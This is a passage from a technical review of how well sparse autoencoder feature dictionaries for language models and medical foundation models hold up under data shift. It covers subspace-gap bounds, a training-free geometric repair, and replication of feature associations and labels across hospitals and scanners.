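$$M_{\text{home}} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad M_{\text{new}} = \begin{pmatrix} 3.25 & 1.30 \\ 1.30 & 1.75 \end{pmatrix}$$

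The horizontal direction now captures 4 cos² 30° + 1 sin² 30° = 3.25 of the total 5 units and loses 1.75. The best direction, along the new axis, still loses 1, so the excess is 0.75. The gap is √2 × sin 30°, or about 0.71, and its square is 0.5. Both bounds on the excess equal (4 − 1)/2 × 0.5 = 0.75. They are equal here because there are only two eigenvalues, but in more dimensions they can be far apart. The bound on the gap is looser, even in this simple case. The two matrices are 2.12 apart, so the bound is 2/3 × 2.12 = 1.41, twice the true gap.

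### A repair without training

Lim and colleagues' repair, the Geometry-Adaptive Explainer, needs about 2,048 unlabeled embeddings from the new data. It uses them to estimate the new active subspace, then rotates the dictionary's main subspace onto it, choosing the rotation that changes the dictionary least. This step discards any part of the dictionary entries that lay outside the main subspace.

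The next step refits the dictionary directions to reconstruct the new embeddings more accurately. The encoder stays fixed, so each feature activates on the same inputs and as strongly as before. Because the activations don't change, the refit is a linear regression. Two penalties discourage the directions from leaving the active subspace and from moving far from the rotated dictionary.

The two-dimensional case shows why the refit matters. Suppose the dictionary has one feature, whose activation is the horizontal component of the embedding, positive or negative. Before the repair, its direction is (1, 0) and the squared error on the new data is 1.75. Rotating the direction by 30 degrees to (0.87, 0.5) reduces the gap to zero, but the error only falls to 1.32 because the encoder still measures the horizontal component. The best direction for that activation is (1, 0.4), which reduces the error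 to 1.23 but brings back a gap of 0.20. Reaching the minimum error of 1 would also require a new encoder.

Both steps have exact solutions that can be calculated directly. Not counting the search for good settings, one run took 0.5 seconds for GPT-2 Small and 2.9 seconds for Pythia-1.4B, two small language models. Retraining the dictionaries took about 39 minutes and four hours, respectively.

### Repairs that need training

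The obvious alternative is to retrain the dictionary on the new data. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) gives some support for this, since SAEs trained only on medical text explained more of the variance in a model's activity than general-purpose SAEs did. But medical text presumably differs from general text much more than one hospital's reports differ from another's.

Further training on new data can also make a dictionary worse at representing the kind of data it was first trained on. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) took a dictionary trained on general educational text and trained it further on United Nations debates. The share of variance it explained rose from 0.69 to 0.85 on the debates but fell from 0.72 to 0.52 on general text.

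Their own method, SAEBoost, leaves the original dictionary unchanged and trains a second, smaller SAE on the error $x-\hat{x}$, the part of each embedding that the first one fails to reconstruct. The two outputs are then added together. With 1,024 extra features, the variance explained rose to 0.77 on the debates and changed by less than 1% on general text. The gains were larger for chemistry (0.57 to 0.72) and Russian (0.46 to 0.73). At a new hospital, the old features would keep their activations and only the new ones would need labels, but any old feature that fired on the wrong patients would continue to do so.

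Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, suspect that dictionaries go wrong when their training text is unfamiliar to the model. They therefore had each model write its own text and trained the dictionary on that. For one model, two dictionaries trained this way from different random starts shared 29% of their features, compared with 13–22% for dictionaries trained on collections of instructions. Ordinary web text worked about as well as the model's own writing, and slightly better for most models. Many medical foundation models only turn images into embeddings, so they can't generate training data this way.

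### Tests on language models

Lim and colleagues first tested a toy network with 128 inputs and 256 internal numbers, gradually rotating and stretching its input data. As the shift grew, the fixed dictionary's gap and reconstruction error both rose, while the repaired dictionary's gap stayed near zero and its error barely changed.

The next experiments used GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B, where the "embedding" is the list of numbers at one layer. The new data were web text from after the models' training, company financial filings, and prompts designed to induce false answers. The experiments tested SAEs and transcoders, a related tool that uses sparse features of a layer's input to predict its output.

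Their main measure of faithfulness is comprehensiveness. They replace the model's internal numbers with the dictionary's reconstruction, remove the 32 most important features, and measure how far the target word's score falls. They divide this by the change in the score when all the features are removed. If the score is 10 with every feature, 6 with none and 7 without the top 32, comprehensiveness is (10 − 7)/(10 − 6) = 0.75. It can exceed 1, because some of the remaining features may lower the target word's score. A second measure averages the same ratio over removals of between one and 128 features. A third is the change in the model's prediction error when the reconstruction replaces the original numbers.

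These are the comprehensiveness scores for the SAEs, where Lim and colleagues treat higher as better:

| Model and new data | Fixed | Retrained | SAEBoost | FaithfulSAE | Geometric repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, newer web text | 0.796 | 0.856 | 0.786 | 0.760 | 0.871 |
| GPT-2, financial filings | 0.667 | 0.797 | 0.650 | 0.683 | 0.809 |
| GPT-2, misleading prompts | 1.134 | 1.276 | 1.243 | 1.082 | 1.303 |
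| Pythia, newer web text | 1.536 | 1.681 | 1.451 | 1.642 | 1.677 |
| Pythia, financial filings | 1.690 | 1.848 | 1.598 | 1.769 | 1.946 |
| Pythia, misleading prompts | 1.425 | 1.855 | 1.830 | 1.678 | 1.885 |

The geometric repair scored highest in five of the six cases, and in all six with transcoders. It also did well on prediction error. For the GPT-2 SAE on misleading prompts, it reduced the change in error from 0.041 with the fixed dictionary to 0.002.

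The improvement was slight on Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model. Lim and colleagues used a public SAE with 131,072 features and tested only the misleading prompts. Comprehensiveness rose from 0.789 to 0.794, and the change in prediction error fell from 0.065 to 0.060. The repair took about 30 seconds, compared with almost five and a half hours for fine-tuning.

The comparison with retraining deserves some caution. In three of the six SAE cases, the retrained dictionary distorted the model's predictions more than the fixed dictionary did, even though it had been trained on the new kind of text. A better-trained dictionary might have compared more favorably with the repair. Lim and colleagues also chose the repair's settings separately for each kind of shift, and their main results come from a single random seed, without error bars.

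### How well the gap explains the scores

A small gap doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation. Lim and colleagues used the GPT-2 transcoder on the misleading prompts to test whether closing the gap improves explanations, as it should if misalignment is the main cause of poor ones. Rotation alone closed the gap from 7.63 to 0, but comprehensiveness fell from 0.74 to 0.44. Refitting alone left a gap of 5.88 and raised comprehensiveness to 0.85. Rotating and then refitting gave the highest comprehensiveness, 0.96, with a gap of 1.59, so the rotation evidently helps as a starting point for the refit.

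Datasets with similar gaps can have different comprehensiveness scores. With $r=64$, the fixed GPT-2 transcoder had a gap of 9.79 on financial filings and 9.97 on misleading prompts, but its comprehensiveness was 1.03 on the filings and 0.74 on the prompts.

The shifts may not have done much harm by this measure. The GPT-2 transcoder scored 1.01 on fresh text from its original source, slightly worse than on the filings. Pythia's transcoder scored 0.75 on text from its original source and higher on all three kinds of new text. Scores on different texts aren't strictly comparable, but these figures don't show a general decline. The repair also raised the scores on the original sources, to 1.11 for GPT-2 and 0.82 for Pythia, so some of its benefit has nothing to do with a change of data. Lim and colleagues attribute these gains to small differences between any sample and the full training data,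 but they could also come from the refit simply improving an imperfect dictionary.

The account fits SAEs, which most of the medical studies use, less well than transcoders. The largest possible gap at $r=64$ is 11.31. The GPT-2 SAE was already 9.76 away from the active subspace of its own training data, and the gap was 10.98 on financial filings. Two unrelated subspaces of this size would typically be about 10.8 apart, so the dictionary's main subspace was no closer to the new data than a random one would be. Yet the SAE still reconstructed the model's activity well enough that the model's prediction error changed by only 0.009.

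This is possible because an SAE can use directions outside its main subspace. Suppose most of a dictionary's entries point roughly horizontally and one, for fluid, points vertically. At a hospital with many liver patients, the vertical direction might have the most energy, and the gap for $r=1$ would be close to its maximum. The dictionary could still rebuild those patients' embeddings with its fluid feature. A large gap can therefore reflect a change in patient mix that doesn't make the dictionary's reconstructions worse.

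Energy is also a poor guide to medical importance. A finding that adds 2 units along its own direction in one patient per thousand contributes only 0.001 × 2² = 0.004 to the energy, so a dictionary could miss it with almost no increase in projection loss. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an extreme case in a vision model, where a single direction held 96% of the variance. The SAE left only 1.3% of the total variance unexplained, but it left 34% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

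### What the repair leaves unchanged

Because the encoder stays the same, the repair cannot correct a feature that fires on the wrong thing. If an ascites feature starts firing on blurred scans at a new hospital, it will fire on the same scans after the repair. The refit may even move the feature's direction towards blur, since that would reconstruct those embeddings better, and the feature would still be labelled "ascites".

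The repair would not affect medical uses of a dictionary that depend on the activations and not on the decoder directions, such as Holland and colleagues' odds ratios and Witte and colleagues' relapse predictions. It could affect an audit like the one by Kim and colleagues, who ran their tumour detector on rebuilt embeddings.

In such an audit, the repair could change the explanation. Lim and colleagues give an example in which GPT-2 should predict the word "American". Before the repair, three selected features in the fixed dictionary together favoured unrelated words over nationalities, with a score of −0.55. After the repair, the same features with the same activations favoured nationalities, with a score of +1.39. Such reversals were uncommon in a broader check, where 93% to 96% of the contributions kept their sign. An auditor would still have to decide which dictionary describes the model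 correctly.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, partly support concentrating on the directions. They created artificial data with known concepts and tested SAEs on combinations of concepts absent from training. The SAEs failed. Replacing the encoder with a slower method that solves for each input's activations afresh did not fix the problem, but the same method worked almost perfectly when given the true directions. The learned directions were therefore the main fault, though they were already wrong before the data changed. The experiment also suggests that recalculating the activations helps once the directions are right, which the geometric repair doesn't do.

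Even retraining both parts may not restore the individual features. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) derived equivalent bounds on the excess loss when the model changes but its dictionary does not. They repeatedly trained two language models on their own output, fine-tuned the original SAE after each round, and compared the results with models trained on real text. Fine-tuning largely restored reconstruction. But for the smaller model, Pythia-160M, predictors limited to one or a few features still did worse than in the comparison model, while predictors using all the features did about as well. The larger model, Gemma-2-2B, showed no such lasting loss.

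Gupte and colleagues explain this with a rotation inside the subspace. A dictionary with the directions (1, 0) for fluid and (0, 1) for gas spans the whole plane, and so does one with both directions turned by 45 degrees. If the activations can take any value, both dictionaries rebuild every embedding equally well and the gap between them is zero. But each feature in the second dictionary mixes fluid with gas.

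### Evidence from clinical data

No published clinical study seems to have measured the faithfulness gap of a feature dictionary between hospitals. Some studies have measured related properties of medical data without using SAEs.

Part of a second-moment shift may be a change in the average embedding, which is easy to correct. Vanchhay, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination*, subtracted each hospital's average from the embeddings of 5,036 stomach-tissue slides from five Korean hospitals. Ten unlabelled slides were enough to apply the correction to a new hospital. In their main comparison, though, the average AUC for detecting cancer at hospitals left out of training rose only from 0.820 to 0.827, which could be due to chance.

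Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) came closest to measuring the gap in *It's the Geometry, Not the Model*. They represented each person's brain activity by the correlations between pairs of brain regions, and found the main subspace of these data at each of 16 sites in an autism dataset. They then measured the overlap between pairs of sites, which can be converted to a gap because the squared gap between $k$-dimensional subspaces equals $2k(1-\text{overlap})$. The sites' subspaces were only weakly aligned, but sampling noise may account for part of this because some sites had as few as 20 participants.

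Classifiers trained at one site tended to do better at sites with more overlap, even after Fan and colleagues adjusted for differences in age, sex, sample size, share of patients and average brain connectivity. They also artificially rotated the data from the six largest sites without changing the average or the eigenvalues. Classifier performance fell towards chance when they rotated the main subspace, but not when they applied rotations of the same size in directions unrelated to the diagnosis.

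However, overlap doesn't always predict performance. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) measured how much of the cell-type information in models of blood-cell images lay in the directions that differ between scanners. The share ranged from 3% to 16% and did not correlate with how much accuracy each model lost on other datasets (rank correlation −0.03). This overlap differs from the overlap between two sites' main subspaces, so the result doesn't contradict the brain-scan study.

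## What happened when fixed dictionaries were taken to new hospitals

The most direct test of a dictionary's stability is to apply it unchanged to another hospital's data, which only a few research groups have done. Their tests cover CT scans, radiology reports, laboratory results, brain scans, chest X-rays and tissue slides, but each measures only some of the six kinds of stability, and most examine a small part of the dictionary.

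### Features that predict later disease

Glyph is the largest of these tests. Holland and colleagues trained its dictionaries on 15,331 CT scans from 11,009 patients at Stanford's main hospital, along with the patients' radiology reports and laboratory results. They then froze all 4,285 features and tested which ones were associated with any of 141 later diagnoses.

For each diagnosis, a scan counts as a case if the patient first received the diagnosis one to four years later, and as a control if the patient never received it and had at least four years of follow-up. A logistic regression then gives the odds ratio for each feature.

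There were 4,285 × 141 = 604,185 possible associations, and many would look significant by chance. Holland and colleagues therefore required a p-value below 0.05/604,185, or about 8 in 100 million, and an odds ratio above 1. In the training data, 4,463 associations involving 397 features met both criteria.

The standard for replication was lower. The odds ratio again had to be above 1, but the significance test allowed about 5% of the accepted associations to be false. These were the results:

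| Patients | Number of patients | CT scans | Associations that replicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out Stanford patients | 3,667 | 5,137 | 3,095 of 4,463 (69.3%) |
| Community hospital | 17,224 | 25,803 | 3,314 of 4,463 (74.3%) |
| Four Mayo Clinic hospitals | 6,085 | 14,199 | 1,701 of 3,109 (54.7%) |

The Mayo Clinic figure leaves out laboratory features, because only 29% of the scans there came with laboratory results.

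The first row is a baseline because its patients attended the hospital where the dictionaries came from. Even there, three in ten associations did not replicate. More associations replicated at the community hospital, which Holland and colleagues attribute to its larger number of patients.

### How study design changes the replication rate

The precision of an odds ratio depends mainly on the number of cases. Let $\beta$ be the logarithm of the odds ratio. For a fairly weak association, its standard error is roughly

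$$\text{SE}(\beta) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{N\,p\,(1-p)}}$$

where $N$ is the number of scans in the comparison and $p$ is the share of them that are cases. For a rare disease, $N\,p\,(1-p)$ is close to the number of cases.

For cirrhosis of the liver, the held-out Stanford data have 39 cases and 2,346 controls, so the standard error is about 0.16. The community hospital has 147 cases and 2,487 controls, which gives a standard error of about 0.085. A feature could be equally stable in both places, with a true odds ratio of 1.5 ($\beta$ = 0.41), and still replicate at different rates. With the study's significance thresholds, its association would replicate about 65% of the time in the held-out Stanford patients and over 99% of the time at the community hospital.

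The community hospital's advantage comes from its cases, not its total size. It has nearly five times as many patients as the held-out Stanford group, but only about 10% more scans in the cirrhosis comparison. The selection rules exclude about 90% of its scans, probably because many patients lack four years of follow-up.

A comparison with diagnosis codes supports this explanation. Holland and colleagues repeated the analysis using patients' diagnosis codes instead of the features, so it involved no foundation models or dictionaries. The replication rate still rose, from 49.1% in the held-out Stanford patients to 63.9% at the community hospital. The features replicated more often than the codes in both groups.

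The strict threshold at the original hospital makes replication harder. The training data contain 110 cirrhosis cases, so an association needs an estimated odds ratio of about 1.67 to pass. A feature with a true odds ratio of 1.5 passes only if chance inflates the estimate, which will then tend to fall in any new group of patients. Some apparent losses at a new hospital therefore reflect overestimates at the original one.

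Other choices make replication easier. An association counts as replicated if it has the same direction and is significant, even if it is much weaker. For example, the report feature R85, labelled "liver cirrhosis and varices", had an odds ratio for primary liver cancer of 2.45 in the training data. The association counted as replicated in all three test groups, with odds ratios of 2.55 in the held-out Stanford patients, 1.73 at the community hospital and 1.64 at the Mayo Clinic.

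These odds ratios are also less certain than their small p-values suggest. The outcome tables list only four held-out Stanford scans that preceded a diagnosis of liver or bile duct cancer, and some may come from the same patient. Holland and colleagues treat every scan as an independent observation, although the average Mayo patient contributed 2.3 scans. Repeated scans of one person tend to look alike and precede the same diagnoses, so counting them separately makes the evidence seem stronger than it is.

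The rule for choosing controls may have a similar effect. A very ill patient who dies three years after a scan can be a case but not a control, because controls need four years of follow-up. Features that reflect severe illness could then appear to predict many diseases at every hospital that uses this rule.

Four features were each associated with more than half of the 141 diagnoses: I87 (an unexplained pattern around the liver and bile ducts) and laboratory features for low blood-cell counts, impaired bile flow and raised blood urea nitrogen. Together they account for 348 of the 4,463 associations, and 338 of those replicated at the community hospital. Without them, the replication rate there would be 72.3% instead of 74.3%, so they don't explain the overall result.

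Many of the unadjusted associations replicate because sick patients have worse outcomes everywhere, so their replication is weak evidence about the particular feature. When Holland and colleagues adjusted each association for age, sex, other patient characteristics and up to ten related features, only 26.8% of the original associations remained significant in the training data, as did 20.7% of those tested at the Mayo Clinic. The ascites feature lost 54 of its 68 associations in the training data.

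### What changed at the Mayo Clinic

Sample size explains less of the Mayo Clinic's lower rate. The clinic had 137 cirrhosis cases, almost as many as the community hospital, but very few cases of some other diagnoses. Its data include 120 scans that preceded a first diagnosis of stage 4 chronic kidney disease, but only four that preceded a first diagnosis of stage 3, which is usually more common. Stanford's training data include 93 such scans for stage 4 and 341 for stage 3.

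Such a large reversal probably comes from how the hospitals record the diagnosis or how the study groups the codes. With only four cases, an association with an odds ratio of 1.5 would replicate less than a tenth of the time, even if it had not changed.

Different coding could also explain the failure of the metastatic disease feature, R64, as Holland and colleagues suspect. But it doesn't seem to explain the difference in replication rates between image and report features, since both were checked against the same diagnosis codes, although they were associated with different sets of diagnoses. The average replication rate of 33.8% given for the Mayo Clinic apparently refers to report features, because the rate for reports and images together was 54.7%. That would put the rate for image features at about 63%.

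The report dictionary's reconstructions got steadily worse from the held-out Stanford patients to the community hospital and then the Mayo Clinic, while reconstruction of the image embeddings stayed good, so the reports themselves may have changed. Radiologists at different hospitals may organise their findings differently or use different standard phrases, and a text model could represent those habits along with the findings.

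The dictionary is probably not the only reason the feature-based predictors did worse at the Mayo Clinic, because predictors that used the full report embeddings, without an SAE, also did worse there. At the community hospital, the report dictionary lost no more predictive information than it had at Stanford. Using features instead of full embeddings lowered the average AUC from 0.72 to 0.63 in the held-out Stanford patients and from 0.68 to 0.62 at the community hospital. For CT scans, the features predicted about as well as the full embeddings in both groups.

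The labels of report features held up better than their associations. A label passed if the language model could use it to sort at least 75% of the reports correctly. In the held-out Stanford patients, 88.6% of the labels passed. Holland and colleagues report that 76.6% generalised to the community hospital and 86.7% to the Mayo Clinic, even though the fewest associations replicated there.

These figures cover only features with at least one significant association, since the study did not label the rest. Image features were harder to label, and the accompanying radiology reports supported a label for only 52.5% of them. Some of the others still correspond to visible findings. When radiologists looked at scans that activated one unlabelled feature, I76, they saw severely distended, fluid-filled loops of bowel.

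At least one failure at the Mayo Clinic doesn't seem to be due to too few cases or a bad label. After adjustment, the cirrhosis feature R85 had an odds ratio for later liver transplantation between 2.06 and 2.15 in the three other groups. At the Mayo Clinic it was 0.99, despite 154 cases, far more than in any other group. A hospital that performs many transplants may attract patients who differ from those elsewhere in ways the adjustment doesn't capture.

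### Brain scans from two research cohorts

Nerrise, Yin and colleagues (2026) reported a much higher figure for brain MRI in *GeoSAE*. They trained dictionaries on BrainIAC's embeddings of 13,218 scans from ADNI, a long-running study of Alzheimer's disease. They then applied one dictionary, without retraining, to 1,266 scans from AIBL, a similar Australian study.

A standard SAE worked poorly on these embeddings, since only 23 of its 1,536 features were ever active. Nerrise and colleagues added a training penalty that encourages scans with similar embeddings to have similar feature scores. The penalty applies before the sparsity rule removes the lower scores, so it also trains features that would otherwise never become active. This raised the number of active features to 161.

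They labelled each feature by the patient characteristic it correlated with most strongly after adjustment for age. Their main results cover the 16 most frequently active features, of which five related to Alzheimer's disease, six to sex and five to a genetic risk factor. They report that all 16 replicated in AIBL. The correlation between the features' activation strengths in the two cohorts was 0.97, compared with 0.74 for the standard SAE.

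This correlation has one data point per feature, so it tests whether features that are strong in one cohort are also strong in the other. If three features had average activations of 6, 4 and 2 in ADNI and 3, 2 and 1 in AIBL, the correlation would be perfect even though every feature was half as strong in AIBL. It would also be perfect if each feature had the same average in both cohorts but was active in different kinds of patients.

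Nerrise and colleagues used a rank correlation, which is even less sensitive to such changes. If each of the 16 features swapped places with a neighbour in the ranking, the correlation would still be 0.976.

Using only the 16 most frequent features also favours a high result. Each scan can activate only 16 features, so the 16 most frequent ones probably account for much of the activity in most scans. Averages are more precise for frequent features than for rare ones, so the ranking of frequent features is easier to reproduce. The result provides little information about the other 145 live features, which could include those for unusual findings.

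The features' correlation with diagnosis is more informative about what they represent. Nerrise and colleagues measured this correlation, adjusted for age, for each feature that was live in both cohorts. The values from the two cohorts had a correlation of 0.89, so features more closely related to Alzheimer's disease in ADNI tended to be so in AIBL too. This held even though about 53% of ADNI participants had mild cognitive impairment, compared with 13.5% in AIBL, where most participants were healthy.

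Measurement probably differed less between the two cohorts than it would between two ordinary hospitals. Both cohorts supplied T1-weighted scans, and the researchers processed them in the same way, removing the skull from the images, correcting uneven brightness and aligning the brains. Using a single scan type also avoids a difficulty seen in Luu and Tuchinov's tests, where BrainIAC did badly when a classifier had to distinguish types of MRI scan in a new dataset. The study does not compare the cohorts' scanners or settings.

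In each layer of BrainIAC, between 11 and 29 features were still associated with the scanner's manufacturer. They were concentrated in the last three layers, while the main results come from layer nine. An Alzheimer's label doesn't rule out that a feature also responds to the manufacturer, because the labelling method assigns each feature only one category and doesn't include the scanner as an option.

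The study's most clinically relevant result was not tested externally. In ADNI, the 16 features predicted which patients with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's disease, with an AUC of 0.746. In AIBL, only 11 such patients developed the disease, too few to repeat the analysis.

### Tissue slides from new sources

In pathology, researchers can compare a feature with something they can count. In *Learning biologically relevant features in a pathology foundation model using sparse autoencoders*, Le, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of 3,072 features for a model from the company PathAI. They used 1.1 million image patches covering cancer, bowel inflammation and liver disease, with several kinds of stain.

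One feature, SAE-1736, was active on plasma cells, a type of immune cell. On slides of breast, lung and prostate cancer from TCGA, its activation correlated at 0.70 with the number of plasma cells and at less than 0.1 with the number of any other cell type examined. Le and colleagues then applied the dictionary to slides of melanoma and head and neck cancer from CPTAC, another public collection, and report that SAE-1736 still represented plasma cells.

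This test is demanding in one respect, because both the organs and the source of the slides changed. But another PathAI model, not pathologists, counted the cells. If unfamiliar slides led both models to misclassify other cells as plasma cells, the feature and the count would still agree.

The evidence for other cell types is weaker. The best correlations on TCGA were 0.63 for lymphocytes, 0.38 for macrophages, 0.37 for cancer cells and 0.21 for fibroblasts. For CPTAC, Le and colleagues again plotted the highest correlation for each cell type. If they chose the best feature separately in each collection, high correlations would show that the dictionary had a suitable feature for each collection, but not that the same feature worked in both.

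The researchers also compared feature activations on images from one scanner model, the GT450, with those on all other images. They used Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. For the five features that best matched the cell types, Cohen's d was moderate in the AI model's early layers and close to zero in its last layer.

Similar averages don't prove that the scanner had no effect, because the scanners had imaged different tissue. One scanner could make a feature more active while its slides contained fewer of the relevant cells, and the two differences would cancel out. The test also covered only five of the 3,072 features. Other features in the dictionary responded to blur, marker ink and tissue folds, which are likely to vary between laboratories.

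*Evaluating the Utility of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting a Pathology Foundation Model*, a later version of the study, still claims that the features generalise to new data. Its abstract adds that SAEs have limitations and that more work is needed before each feature represents a single concept.

### The same biopsies on three scanners

Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026) provide a better test of scanner differences in *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*. Their dictionary has 2,048 features for squares of prostate tissue about 32 micrometres wide. They first trained it on 4,048 biopsy slides from Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands.

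They then trained it further on 812 tissue samples in which pathologists had outlined the growth patterns used to grade prostate cancer. This step adjusted the dictionary until 69 features matched the outlines. In most other studies, researchers label features only after training them, so these results may be better than an ordinary dictionary would achieve.

Zafeiriou and colleagues applied the finished dictionary to biopsies from another hospital and to PAR, a collection of 339 biopsies from a Middle Eastern population. Each PAR biopsy had been through three scanners, made by Leica, Grundium and Hamamatsu. The table gives the reconstruction error as a share of the embedding's squared length, and the share of total activation that came from the 69 named features in areas the system classed as tumour:

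| Slides | Reconstruction error | Active features per square | Activation from named features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radboud test slides | 0.21 | 48.1 | 42% |
| External hospital | 0.25 | 50.4 | 41% |
| PAR, Leica scanner | 0.26 | 46.7 | 38% |
| PAR, Grundium scanner | 0.27 | 50.8 | 38% |
| PAR, Hamamatsu scanner | 0.25 | 48.7 | 31% |

The number of active features is informative here because Zafeiriou and colleagues set an activation threshold on the Radboud slides and kept it everywhere else, whereas Glyph's TopK rule fixes the maximum in advance. A large shift could have activated many more features or far fewer, but the average stayed close to 48.

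Reconstruction was about equally good on all three scanners, so checking the reconstruction error alone would have missed the problem with Hamamatsu scans. The named features contributed less on those scans, and the grading network, which takes all 2,048 features as input, also did worse. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the network's agreement with the two pathologists who graded nearly all the biopsies was 0.80 and 0.75 on Leica scans, 0.81 and 0.80 on Grundium scans, and 0.66 and 0.63 on Hamamatsu scans.

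All three pathologists placed one biopsy in Grade Group 5, the most serious category. The system gave the same grade when it used the Leica or Grundium scan, but it placed the tissue in Grade Group 4 when it used the Hamamatsu scan.

The problem probably starts in the embeddings. Zafeiriou and colleagues also trained a grading network directly on the embeddings, without a dictionary, and it lost accuracy on Hamamatsu scans in even more comparisons. If the foundation model represents the tissue differently, a fixed dictionary can reconstruct the altered representation accurately and still describe the disease differently. Witte and colleagues try to avoid such changes by masking features that differ between acquisition set-ups.

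The named features continued to identify the right tissue in other tests. Cribriform glands, which look like a sieve under the microscope, are a sign of more aggressive cancer. On 2,122 image patches from the external hospital, the combined activation of the 24 cribriform features identified these glands with an AUC of 0.849, compared with 0.822 for a network trained directly on the pathologists' outlines.

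The external test slides came from only 21 patients, so the 95% confidence interval for the features' AUC is wide, from 0.723 to 0.984. The AUC fell to 0.789 when the features were used to distinguish cribriform glands from other forms of the same Gleason pattern. This task is harder because the glands look more alike, but it better tests whether a specific label such as "cribriform" is accurate.

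### Does a feature still affect the model's output?

Most of these studies compare features with patients or tissue. *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* (2026) instead tests how changing features affects the output of RadVLM, a model that writes chest X-ray reports. The researchers trained SAEs on the MIMIC-CXR dataset and chose features to strengthen or suppress while the model writes.

They then used the same SAEs, features and settings on 3,307 X-ray studies from Indiana University. The altered model missed 850 fewer findings than the original but reported 223 more false ones. Both changes were in the same direction as on MIMIC-CXR.

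The total number of significant errors fell by 713 on the Indiana data but did not fall on MIMIC-CXR. The researchers attribute the difference to Indiana's shorter reports, for which the reduction in missed findings outweighed the increase in false ones. A fixed set of features can therefore have the same kind of effect at different hospitals but be more useful at some than at others.

This experiment changed many features together, across four layers of the model, so we can't tell from it whether each feature kept its own effect. Some could have become weaker while others became stronger. Zafeiriou and colleagues measured effects more specifically by removing the features for one growth pattern at a time. When they removed the 16 features for Gleason pattern 3, 97.6% of the network's pattern 3 classifications on Radboud slides disappeared, but they give no corresponding figure for the external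 hospital.

*Sparse Concept Channels in Frozen 3D CT Vision Encoders* (2026) offers related evidence from a method that doesn't use an SAE dictionary. The method selects a few informative channels from a CT model's embeddings for each finding and uses them to help write reports. When the researchers fitted it at one hospital and applied it at another, it kept about 82% of its original F1 score, which combines the share of findings detected with the share of reported findings that are correct. The score covers the selected channels as a group, so it doesn't show which of them caused the loss.

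### A transferred model with a new dictionary

In *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) examined FlatASCEND, a model that represents a patient's history as a sequence of diagnoses, test results and treatments. They trained it on MIMIC-IV and INSPECT, which each come from a single hospital. They then applied it without further training to eICU, which covers intensive care stays at 208 American hospitals.

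Sainsbury and colleagues call this zero-shot transfer because FlatASCEND received no training on the eICU data. But they did train new SAEs on the model's internal activity for eICU patients, and they trained the mortality predictors on eICU data too. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether a fixed dictionary remains stable.

The FlatASCEND results do show that a new dictionary can retain useful information from a transferred model. Using the first 48 hours of each stay, the SAE features on eICU predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.871, compared with 0.880 for the model's full internal representation. The loss was larger on MIMIC-IV, where the model had been trained, with an AUC of 0.836 for the SAE features and 0.914 for the full representation. Counting the events in each patient's record gave an AUC of 0.864 on MIMIC-IV, better than the SAE features.

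Without the 48-hour limit, when the predictors could use the entire stay, the AUC for the eICU features rose to 0.998. Records from the end of a stay can include comfort care orders and the withdrawal of treatment, which show that a patient is dying. A transfer study that used these records could report nearly perfect accuracy at every hospital without testing whether its features detect risk early enough to help.

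Sainsbury and colleagues also report results by race and ethnicity. The AUC for the SAE features was 0.864 for white patients, 0.911 for Black patients and 0.878 for Hispanic patients. The figures for Black and Hispanic patients are based on 28 and 10 deaths, too few for a reliable comparison. The AUCs also measure the accuracy of the whole predictor, which can be equally accurate in two groups while relying on different features in each.

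None of the fixed-dictionary studies tests whether individual features keep their meaning or associations across ethnic groups. The closest evidence is from the PAR biopsies, which come from a different population than the Radboud slides. On Leica scans, the grading network agreed with PAR's pathologists almost as well as they agreed with one another. That is encouraging for the system as a whole, but Zafeiriou and colleagues did not check the 69 named features against outlines of PAR tissue.

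### The tests compared

The table lists the tests according to what the researchers kept fixed and which kinds of stability they measured.

| Study | Source of the dictionary | New data | Stability measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holland and colleagues | Stanford CT scans, reports and laboratory results | Community hospital and four Mayo Clinic hospitals | Reconstruction, meaning, association | 74.3% and 54.7% of associations replicated; 76.6% and 86.7% of report labels generalised |
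| Nerrise and colleagues | ADNI brain scans | AIBL brain scans | Activation, association | Correlation of 0.97 for the strengths of 16 frequent features and 0.89 for links with diagnosis |
| Le and colleagues | 1.1 million varied tissue patches | CPTAC slides; different scanners | Activation, meaning | Plasma-cell feature held; five cell features differed little by scanner |
| Zafeiriou and colleagues | Radboud biopsies, then tissue outlined by pathologists | External hospital; the same PAR biopsies on three scanners | Reconstruction, activation, meaning | AUC of 0.849 for cribriform glands; named features less active on one scanner |
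| *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* | MIMIC-CXR chest X-rays | Indiana University chest X-rays | Effect of a group of features | 850 fewer missed findings and 223 more false ones |
| Sainsbury and colleagues | A new dictionary trained on eICU | eICU | None for a fixed dictionary | AUC of 0.871 with features and 0.880 with the full representation |

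## Whether a feature's label still fits at another hospital

Most of Holland and colleagues' report labels still fit at the Mayo Clinic, even though many of the features' associations with later disease did not hold there. A label may not fit at another hospital, because it describes the inputs that activate a feature, and those depend partly on which patients the hospital treats. The label can therefore become misleading even if the feature responds to each kind of patient exactly as before.

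### How researchers make and test a label

Researchers label a feature by describing the inputs that activate it most strongly. They then test the label on inputs they did not use to write it.

Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, followed this procedure with 3,072 features of a text-embedding model. Their dictionary came from CURE, a collection of medical questions and passages. For each feature they labelled, they gave the language model MedGemma the five passages and five questions that activated it most, and two passages that did not activate it. MedGemma wrote a topic, a short description and up to ten keywords.

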